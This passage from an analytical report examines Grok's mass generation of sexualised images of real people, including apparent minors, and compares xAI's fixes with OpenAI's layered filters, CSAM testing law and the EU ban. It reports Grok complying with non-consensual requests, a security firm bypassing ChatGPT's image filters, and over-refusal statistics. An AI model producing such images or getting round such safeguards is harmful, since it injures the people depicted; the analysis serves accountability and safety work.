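Random sampling adds little error to the main figure. The standard error of a share p in a sample of n is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.34 percentage points here, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The figure for children is less precise, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it is based on only 101 images.

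The classifier is a larger source of error. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to label the images and reported an F1 score of 95%, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall R, the share of sexualised images that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The true number is the flagged number multiplied by precision (P) and divided by recall (R). If P and R are equal, false alarms and missed images cancel out. But an F1 score of 95% is also possible with P = 1 and R = 0.905, in which case the classifier missed many images and the true total is about 3.3 million. With the two values swapped, it is about 2.7 million. If the score applies to images like those in the sample, the uncertainty from the classifier could therefore be ten times that from sampling. CCDH checked every image of a child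 by hand, which removes false alarms but does not find images the classifier missed.

The total depends most on the definition. CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. It did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate edits of real photographs from pictures of people who don't exist (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Its estimate of three million therefore covers sexualised pictures in general, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many were made without consent.

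Other analysts used different samples and definitions. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh reviewed the images Grok's account posted during one day in early January (Bloomberg, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026).

| Analysis | Images examined | What counted | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 at random, 29 December to 8 January | Sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or sexual fluids; any sex or age | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days | Classifier errors; consent unknown |
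| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, 1 to 7 January | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days | Two classifiers, with only a selection checked by hand |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%, with no total | Not exhaustive; 100 images checked by hand |
| Genevieve Oh | One day of posts, early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour | A single day |

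Oh's figure converts to about 112 a minute, and Conger and colleagues' to about 139. Both are below 190 but within a factor of two of it. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and chose a conservative method, which probably explains much of the gap. Bouchaud's hand check of 100 images could confirm the 53% only to within about ten points either way, and the report's claims are limited to its own sample.

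The results on children differ more. Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualised. A manual search of these images found 30 of girls or very young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, while CCDH's figure was 0.5%. Bouchaud's sample ended on 1 January, before most of the surge, and Bouchaud and CCDH may have drawn the line between teenagers and young adults differently. Neither figure includes images from private chats. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that finds and removes CSAM, separately reported sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok Imagine. Its analysts followed up boasts on a dark web forum and judged the images criminal under UK law (Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026)).

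All four estimates in the table cover only what Grok's account posted on X. In January that account claimed users had generated more than 5.5 billion images in 30 days, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. If that is accurate, the 4.6 million public images that CCDH sampled from were less than 0.1% of the output, and outsiders cannot count the rest.

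### The fixes, in order

X first put the feature behind a paywall. By 9 January, only paying subscribers could get images from Grok's account, though The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-subscribers could still edit pictures. Before the change, verified users made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. If those users carried on as before and nobody else subscribed, output would have fallen by 78%. A paywall may also deter some abusers, because subscribers leave payment details. But subscribers could still order the same pictures, so xAI had reduced the number of victims without ruling out such images of anyone.

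On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis for any user, including subscribers (The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*). This was the first fix aimed at the harm itself, and such images did become less common on X. About half the images in AI Forensics' December sample showed people in minimal attire, but by 13–14 January the share was below 10%. Since X announced the block only on the 14th, either the block took effect earlier or part of the fall was due to the paywall, which had changed who was requesting images. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* concluded that even basic safeguards can be effective.

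The block was narrow. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule against changing what a real person is wearing would avoid the gaps that a list of garments will always have.

In the same announcement, X said that Grok would no longer generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothes where the law forbids it, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) explains, and xAI promised the same for the Grok app. This follows Musk's stated principle that Grok should obey the laws of each country or state. The block presumably depends on where the user is, so a man in a place without such a law could still make such an image of a woman in London, and she could still find it online. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States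 could still make these images in the app after the announcement.

The last measure, screening every prompt and output, doesn't depend on who pays or where they live. Suppose that 10,000 abusive requests arrive in a day, the prompt classifier misses 5% of them, and the image classifier misses 10% of the resulting pictures. If the errors are unrelated, 50 pictures get through. The real number would be higher if the errors are related, as they probably are to some extent, because a request that looks innocent may produce a picture that is only mildly revealing.

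Unlike an ordinary image generator, an image editor has the original photograph. The classifier for finished pictures can therefore check whether the person is wearing noticeably less than before, and withhold the picture if so, without having to determine whether a swimsuit is indecent. That would annoy a few people who want to see themselves in swimwear, but this seems a minor drawback.

### What outsiders found afterwards

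The most important gap was between Grok on X and Grok elsewhere. On 15 January, the day after the announcement, several outlets reported that the separate Grok app and website still generated photorealistic nudes of real people, including in Britain (Futurism). AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 users' conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some involved political figures or people who might be minors.

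In the most careful retest, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told the chatbot, falsely, that the people in the pictures had not consented. In the first round, on 14–16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

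The reporters tried again on 27–28 January, after asking xAI for comment, and Grok complied in 29 of 43 cases (Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*). The rate had fallen from 82% to 67%. To see whether that could be chance, take the overall rate of 74 in 98, or 75.5%:

standard error of the difference = √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.088

(0.818 − 0.674) / 0.088 ≈ 1.6

If nothing had changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. The second round is therefore weak evidence of an improvement, but strong evidence that the fault remained. xAI would not say whether it had changed anything between the rounds.

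Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times across the two rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave no answer, showed a generic error or drew a different, apparently invented person. Some of those may have been safeguards working silently and others ordinary faults. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined every identical or near-identical request. The test used only 98 prompts, all chosen by the reporters, and none asked for nudity or explicit sex, so the results can't show how Grok would have handled worse requests.

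NBC reported on the subject again in April, and WIRED published an investigation in June. WIRED found that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit deepfakes of well-known women, and xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026)). The deepfakes suggest that the company had not thoroughly searched its own servers for what earlier versions had produced. They don't prove that the filters were still failing in June, because users could have made some of them before the January fixes. CCDH had seen the same failure to remove images in January, when 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X a week after the sampling period. Even where X had removed the post, the picture stayed available at its direct address.

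### Missing safeguards or determined users?

xAI's first public answer to reports about sexualised images of children was "Legacy Media Lies". An apology that circulated in Grok's name did not come from the company. A user had asked the chatbot to write it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted. Musk then offered a fuller defence. He said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts sometimes had unexpected results, which the company fixed immediately. He also warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

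SpaceX Super Intelligence responded in the same way when Virginia and Oregon sued it in November 2026. It called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place in Grok. It said it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against the accounts of users who try to break its safeguards and notifies the police (Scripps News). Its parent company is also suing at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make CSAM, according to NDTV.

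The defence is partly fair. Any popular image tool will attract people who spend hours trying to get past its filters, and no company can close every gap before they find it. Companies also deal with spam and fraud through repeated adjustment. The defence is also right that someone who requests a naked picture of a colleague should be held responsible. The Centre for Information Resilience found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse on X on 7 January, so suspending repeat offenders could have helped a good deal.

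AI Forensics found that Grok produced the images in December and January in response to simple, direct requests, so evasion by users does not explain them. Reuters reporters even told Grok that the person had not agreed. The cause was missing safeguards. The gap between X and the app was also a missing safeguard, since by 14 January xAI had a block and had chosen not to apply it everywhere. The leotard images came from an existing rule that was too narrow.

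Virginia's lawsuit alleges that xAI's published instructions told Grok to assume good intent and that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a minor. The second instruction makes some sense in ordinary conversation, where adults often call each other girls. But a tool that sexualises photographs should stop when someone's age is in doubt, and this instruction encourages it to proceed.

It is harder to tell whether other failures came from missing safeguards or from users evading them. The people boasting on the dark web had every reason to look for weaknesses, but the Internet Watch Foundation's finding doesn't establish whether they needed to. The deepfakes that WIRED found could have had either cause. Virginia also claims that users openly shared ways around Grok's limits and that the company was slow to respond. If so, the first users to find a gap were evading a safeguard, but xAI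 was responsible for later failures because it left the gap open after the method became public.

Commercial pressure may explain why xAI released the editor without stronger protections and then withdrew it so gradually. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in December, according to Sensor Tower figures obtained by Siddiqui and colleagues, and X's head of product announced record engagement during the surge. Since then xAI has advertised for more safety staff. It could also publish data to support its account of determined evaders. xAI already reports in its model cards how often Grok complies with harmful requests in text. If it published a similar figure for edits of real people's photographs, and counted plain requests separately from attempts at evasion, outsiders could check how much of the remaining abuse takes any skill.

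## How other image tools restrict pictures of real people and children

Unlike xAI, OpenAI publishes figures on how often harmful pictures get past its image generators' safeguards, and has done so in its system cards since March 2025. The first of these cards, *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), also reported how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests. It accompanied the release of a generator, built into ChatGPT, that could edit uploaded photographs and produce realistic new ones. OpenAI wrote that without safety controls the generator could alter photographs in ways that harmed the people in them. Nine months later, xAI released a tool on X that could alter photographs in the same ways.

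### The layers in ChatGPT's image generator

OpenAI's first safeguard is to use classifiers to reduce the explicit material in its image models' training data, including sexual content involving minors, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Choosing training data gives only imprecise control, so OpenAI also checks each request.

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to OpenAI's image tool and asks for a sexual version. The chat model reads his message first and can refuse to start the image generator. If it goes ahead, classifiers examine the text and the photograph and can block the request before an image is generated. If the request passes both checks, OpenAI
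checks the finished picture with CSAM classifiers and a "reasoning monitor", a model it trained to apply its content policies to images, and shows him the picture only if it passes.

The layers work on different information. The chat model has the whole conversation, which may reveal why the user wants the picture. The last check has the finished picture, which can be worse than what the user asked for, as when Grok Imagine drew women topless without any request for nudity. By September 2026 OpenAI was also assessing the uploaded picture and the request together. For example, a beach photograph and a request for different clothes are each harmless but may be harmful in combination.

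OpenAI adds stricter limits for users it believes to be under 18, and bars children under 13 from its products altogether.

### How many harmless requests the filters blocked

In March 2025 OpenAI tested these layers on conversations written by outside red teamers, synthetic conversations, and prompts meant to resemble ordinary use. It ran each test with the prompt and output filters alone, and again with the chat model's refusals added. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted into failure rates.

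| Test | Harmful output, filters only | Harmful output, with chat refusals | Harmless requests refused, filters only | Harmless requests refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers, all topics | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic, all topics | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Red teamers, erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
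| Synthetic, erotic content | 1.0% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

In the red teamers' conversations, the chat model's refusals reduced harmful output by 1.6 percentage points, but wrongful refusals rose by 8.5 points. Red teamers choose requests close to the limits of the rules, though. With realistic prompts, the system refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests. Those prompts also had the highest rate of harmful output, about 7%. OpenAI did not explain why, but ordinary requests that break a rule may do so less blatantly and be harder to spot.

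For erotic content, the extra layer prevented fewer failures but also blocked fewer harmless requests. The red teamers' set contained only 364 examples, so the fall from 2.9% to 2.1% amounts to about three pictures. The layer still seems worth having, because a user whose request is blocked can reword it or use other software, while the woman in a fake nude can do very little about it.

### When two filters miss the same request

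With the miss rates from the earlier example, 5% for the prompt filter and 10% for the image filter, 5,000 in a million bad requests succeed if the misses are independent, or 0.5%. But if the image filter fails on exactly the 50,000 requests that the prompt filter missed, they all get through. That is 5%, and the second filter has added nothing. In general

share that gets through = a × c

where a is the share of bad requests that the first filter misses, and c is the share of those that the second filter also misses. Testing the second filter separately gives its average miss rate of 10%, but c could be far higher. Two filters trained on the same definition of "sexual" will tend to miss the same borderline pictures.

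OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) has the figures needed to check this on a real product. With prompts designed to elicit forbidden pictures, OpenAI generated 3,112 images, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The prompt filter missed 22.8% of the 685 and the image filter missed 12.7%. If the misses had been independent, the share getting past both would have been

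0.228 × 0.127 ≈ 2.9%, or about 20 images.

Both filters missed the same 27 images, or 3.9%. Their misses overlapped a little, but if they had overlapped completely, 87 images would have got through, so the second filter was well worth adding.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. In that mode the two filters together missed 12.5% of the forbidden images, three times the share in the standard mode. Users would still have seen almost the same proportion of forbidden images, 0.8% of all images against 0.9% in the standard mode, because the thinking mode turned more of the bad requests into harmless pictures. Only 6.7% of its images broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22% in the standard mode. The forbidden images that remained were presumably harder to recognise, which would explain why the filters' miss rate rose when the model improved.

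All these rates are for single attempts, and a determined user will make many. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 200 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The company therefore also has to act against the user's account. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would respond to attempts to obtain CSAM by showing a warning, removing the conversation and suspending the user for 24 hours. Repeat offenders can have their accounts closed and be reported to the police, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

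### Four pictures, then one

For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI tested two versions, called Sunburst and Flare. On prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual content, Sunburst let such a picture through 0.52% of the time and Flare 1.04%, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that none of the differences it found in how often harmful pictures were shown was statistically significant. The percentages would fit a set of just 193 prompts, in which case the three systems let through one, two and four pictures.

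Safety also depended on blocking much more for sexual prompts than for others. Sunburst answered 77% of the adversarial prompts across all topics with a safe picture, but only 10.4% of the sexual ones. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts.

Neither of these 2026 cards reports how many harmless requests the safeguards also block, which matters when they block so much. A system that refused every request would get a perfect score on the published measure. OpenAI measured blocking of harmless requests in March 2025 and could have continued to do so.

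Safeguards that rarely fail can still let through many sexualised pictures of real people when a tool is widely used. When OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, it said people were making about 4 billion images a week with its tools, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). If one request in 100,000 were an attempt to sexualise a real person, there would be 40,000 attempts a week, and safeguards that missed 0.5% of them would let 200 pictures through.

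### Children, celebrities and consent

In March 2025, OpenAI did not allow users to edit realistic photographs of children, although they could still generate pictures of invented children within the usual rules. It enforced this by running a classifier on every upload to detect realistic people and label them as adults or children. It treated a photograph with both an adult and a child as a photograph of a child.

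In a test, OpenAI's classifier recognised 97% of 1,113 realistic pictures of children, so it missed about 33. Only 80% of the pictures it labelled as showing a child did so, which implies about 270 false alarms. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. A young-looking woman of 22 might therefore have been unable to edit her own holiday photographs, but mistaking a child for an adult could put a real child at risk. Google has given developers who use its Imagen models a similarly blunt setting, which allows pictures of no people, adults only (the default) or people of any age.

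OpenAI tried to stop its earlier DALL·E models from drawing any public figure, but from March 2025 it allowed pictures of adult public figures and let those who objected opt out. These pictures were subject to the same rules on erotic and hateful content as edits of uploaded photographs. OpenAI argued that the change would permit satire and educational or historical uses. That is a reasonable aim, but an opt-out protects only people who know about the tool and act first. It also does little for private individuals, whom the model can draw only from an uploaded photograph.

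OpenAI required consent for the use of people's likenesses in Sora 2, a video model it launched in September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded themselves to create a likeness, chose who could use it and could withdraw permission later. This partly solves the consent problem that image-editing tools have, but rules about content are still needed, because a person who lets her friends put her in a comedy sketch has not agreed to appear in a sexual video.

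### Undressed pictures from ChatGPT and Gemini

Grok's rivals have also had failures. In December 2025 WIRED reported that people were using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. WIRED got similar results in limited tests. OpenAI told WIRED that in 2025 it had relaxed some rules on showing adult bodies in non-sexual situations.

But both chatbots declined the requests in Reuters' test of Grok a few weeks later. The two findings can both be true, because the reporters stated that the person had not consented, whereas a plain request for swimwear can look like one from a clothes shop. A chatbot with a low failure rate on sexual content may still make bikini pictures, because the rate counts only pictures that the company's policy forbids.

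Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) reports that the security firm also deliberately got past OpenAI's filters, getting ChatGPT to produce sexualised pictures of real and fictitious people. Mindgard found the weakness on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published its finding on 19 February. The firm later showed that GPT-5.4 could produce gruesome and sometimes sexualised pictures in response to a request that did not directly ask for them. A prompt filter has little to detect in such a request, so the check on the finished picture has to catch the content. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* reports that OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the BBC reviewed examples.

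These failures show that OpenAI's safeguards have gaps, but they are weak evidence that ChatGPT was as dangerous as Grok. Mindgard, a specialist firm, had to look for a way around the filters, while thousands of ordinary X users just told Grok what they wanted. ChatGPT also doesn't automatically post its pictures in reply to the woman they show.

### Models that anyone can run

OpenAI and Google run their image models on their own computers, so every request has to pass their filters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Stable Diffusion is the best-known open image model, and it has a safety filter. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes the filter as a model for identifying images that are not safe for work. The filter is a separate program, so people running Stable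 Diffusion can leave it out. They can also leave out any prompt filter or chat model that a developer might add.

That leaves only one of OpenAI's layers, the filtered training data, and further training can undo its effect. Offenders adapt ordinary image models by training them on large amounts of abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, according to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

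Open models have advantages for researchers, artists and anyone who doesn't want a company to store their pictures. But the developer cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it. xAI was able to tighten Grok's editor in January 2026, though it did so slowly, whereas an open-weight developer has to do nearly all its safety work before release. Websites that host adapted versions can remove them later, which makes them harder to find but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

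### Testing for pictures that are illegal to make

A developer can test a nudity filter by trying to generate nude adults, but testing a CSAM filter the same way may produce illegal images. In November 2025, developers in Britain could face criminal liability for creating and possessing such material even for safety testing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). A developer who measured a model's failure rate by prompting it for these images would therefore risk prosecution each time the model produced one.

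Developers can learn a lot from indirect tests. They can send forbidden requests to the chat model and the prompt filter with the image generator switched off, and count how many would have got through. This tests the early layers but not the generator's output. Developers can also check separately whether the generator draws nude adults and whether it draws realistic children. If it does both, they should assume that it might combine them.

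A rule that is stricter than the law is easier to test. OpenAI banned all edits to photographs of children, so it could test the ban with ordinary, legal photographs. Fully testing a ban on only sexual edits would have required attempts to make illegal pictures.

Developers identify known abuse images with hashes, digital fingerprints that let a company recognise a picture without keeping a copy. OpenAI compares uploads with a database from Thorn, a non-profit that builds tools against child sexual abuse. OpenAI bans users whose uploads match and reports the matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. Newly generated images need a classifier instead, as Grok's pictures on X do.

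Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market. Thorn's and Google's account for most of the use that platforms have disclosed. Classifier makers have little incentive to publish thorough evaluations, and outsiders cannot easily run their own because the pictures they would need are illegal to possess.

OpenAI introduced another classifier on 16 November 2026, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI developed it with NCMEC and offers it free to vetted organisations. OpenAI estimates that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool but finds about the same number of abusive ones. In a test on images from real use, human reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's alerts as previously unknown CSAM,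 according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*.

If the two results come from comparable images, then for every 1,000 images that the old tool flagged, the new one would flag 520, of which about 374 would be CSAM. Reviewers would look at 480 fewer harmless pictures, which would help in a job that few people can do for long. Neither result shows how many abusive pictures both tools miss. Measuring that requires a large collection of pictures already known to be abusive, which very few organisations are allowed to hold.

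### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit concerned with technology's effects on society, persuaded the main AI developers to adopt a set of principles called Safety by Design. OpenAI (2024) listed ten participants, including itself, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. xAI was not among them. The companies promised to remove CSAM from their training data and report it, to stress-test models during development, and to release them only after evaluating them for child safety. They also agreed to publish progress updates every year.

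OpenAI appears to have done much of what it agreed to under the principles. *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes hash matching, running Thorn's classifier on uploads, and reporting all CSAM to the authorities. OpenAI also helps smaller companies, and its *Build with child safety in mind* directs them to hash lists and classifiers. But this is OpenAI's own account, and the principles set no maximum failure rate for models, so a company can do very little stress-testing and still claim to have complied.

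Meta made the same commitments in 2024, yet until August 2025 its internal standards allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta may not have broken any of the detailed commitments, which deal mainly with abuse material. But their stated purpose was to put child safety first at every stage of development, and the people who approved Meta's standards did not do that.

### Permission to test in Britain and the United States

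In November 2025 the British government announced a plan to make direct testing legal by letting ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the testers would examine models before release, and that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The Internet Watch Foundation has since found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

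Parliament has since passed the law. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a "Technology Testing Defence", which lets a minister permit organisations to possess CSAM-generating models for purposes such as testing what they can do. A developer needs this permission before it can use the defence, and it can choose not to apply. For a company like xAI, which released its editor despite repeated warnings, a duty to test would matter more than permission.

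The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a model designed for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force as of late August 2026, according to the Act's text. The government says the offence is aimed at people who adapt models for abuse, not at the developers of the original models. Making CSAM with AI was already illegal in Britain.

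American federal law also covers computer-generated pictures that look just like photographs of a real child, and altered pictures of an identifiable child. It has traditionally had no general exception for testing AI models, so American developers have relied on indirect tests and on partners such as NCMEC. OpenAI's *Introducing Child Safety Blueprint* calls for updated laws on AI-made and altered CSAM and for better reporting by companies. A testing exception like Britain's would be a sensible addition. Requiring the government to name each tester in advance would make it hard for an offender to pose as a researcher.

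## Laws, court orders and lawsuits that reach the release decision

When xAI put Grok's image editor on X in December 2025, British and EU law already required X to assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. Regulators have been slow to decide whether X did so. A Dutch judge acted sooner and ordered xAI in March 2026 to stop generating undressed pictures of people living in the Netherlands. The EU has since banned image tools that lack adequate safeguards against such pictures. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon are suing over what the company told the public, and Oregon is also suing over the release itself.

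### Assessing risks before a launch

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content and to update their risk assessment before making a significant change to their service. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. According to the Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026), Ofcom planned to examine whether X had updated its assessment, taken appropriate steps against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and removed illegal content quickly.

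The duty to update the assessment is the most relevant to the release decision. A button that lets strangers alter any photograph on X is surely a significant change. X's safety teams had warned management about sexual images, so an honest assessment would have included that risk. If X made no assessment, Ofcom could find a breach without determining how many of Grok's pictures were illegal. But a company can record a risk in its assessment and launch anyway.

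In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would determine whether X had complied. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X has not, it will issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. The inquiry will probably take more than a year, although the surge in sexualised images lasted a few weeks.

In the meantime, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this. Ofcom could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, because the Act does not fully cover chatbots, but xAI agreed to several limits after talks with the regulator. It blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothes and later stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography with Grok's image generator. It also prevented its companion characters, including Ani,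 from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

These limits are useful, but they depend on the company's cooperation, and the first may not have worked well. Ofcom dates the first limit to around the opening of the investigation in January, but at the end of that month Reuters reporters still got sexualised pictures of each other from Grok in most of their attempts. A block on British internet addresses also can't stop users abroad.

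The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest platforms to assess every year the risks their services create, and to do so before they introduce a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and said the risks appeared to have materialised. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission followed in February with an investigation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

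### The EU ban

The EU has also amended its AI Act to prohibit certain image tools from 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had not proposed the ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, and their final text was more detailed than either, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The digital rights network EDRi objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators had rushed the ban and should have used the Act's existing process for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

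One prohibition covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Another covers CSAM. A company may not put a system on the market if producing such material is its intended purpose. That catches the specialist undressing apps. A general tool like Grok is prohibited only if it meets both of these conditions, in the text reproduced by Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

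- The forbidden material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Grok's editor would easily have met the first condition if its pictures were explicit enough, because many people had warned of the misuse and plain requests produced it. The second condition is harder to apply because "reliably" is a much more demanding standard than "reasonable". The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that introduce an EU law, partly reconcile the two. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.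 The examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs, much the same safeguards that OpenAI describes in its system cards.

The word "demonstrably" could matter most in practice, because a developer cannot demonstrate that a filter works without measuring how often it fails. The ban therefore encourages tests before release, though it prescribes no particular test and sets no maximum failure rate. Testing for CSAM is risky, but the ban makes an exception where national law provides a defence for people who act with legal authority, and the recitals mention red teaming to check compliance as an example. A developer would still have to find out whether the country it works in recognises that defence. Britain, outside the EU, has created its own defence for authorised testers.

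The ban is much narrower than the scandal that prompted it. "Intimate parts" means the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. The recitals expressly exclude realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal none of these, so a developer could comply fully and still let a user make a picture of a colleague in a swimsuit. CCDH's estimate of three million images included people in swimwear or underwear, and nobody knows how many of the three million the ban would have covered.

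The ban on using such systems also has a gap, because it applies only to "deployers", a term that in the AI Act excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The man with the photograph of his colleague would therefore fall under criminal law and privacy law instead. For open-weight models, the recitals allow regulators to consider how a developer distributes its system when they judge what it should do about misuse. This is sensible, but it means the ban will have the least effect on the tools that are hardest to control.

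The EU's AI Office will enforce the AI Act for Grok on X, because it has sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large platforms. Prohibited practices can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What attorneys general asked for on sycophancy

No comparable ban exists for flattery. The nearest thing to a demand for testing came in December 2025, when more than 40 American attorneys general wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such replies before public release, and to let independent auditors examine the models beforehand and publish the results without the company's approval.

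The letter created no new duty, but attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, so a company that ignored it might later have to explain why. What the developers have published since then only partly meets the letter's requests. xAI's published sycophancy tests still cover factual errors but not delusions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 cards give sycophancy little prominence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access for testing that resembles the audit the attorneys general had in mind, but Transluce tested models the public was already using.

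Virginia and Oregon have based their cases against Grok's developer on what the company said about safety, much as the eight states did against OpenAI in October 2026.

### Removal within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act of May 2025, the main US federal law on intimate images, applies only after someone has published an image. It criminalises publishing intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

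This can help a victim a great deal, particularly since some of Grok's pictures stayed online for weeks. But she has to find the picture first, and the platform then has 48 hours to remove it. At the rate CCDH estimated for the turn of the year, about 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok's account would post around 550,000 more in that time. Like the EU ban, the Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so most bikini pictures fall outside it.

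A removal duty affects the release decision indirectly, if at all. A company that expects thousands of removal requests may decide that a better filter would cost less than the staff to handle them. A company that runs an image generator but hosts no users' posts may not have the duty.

### The Amsterdam judgment

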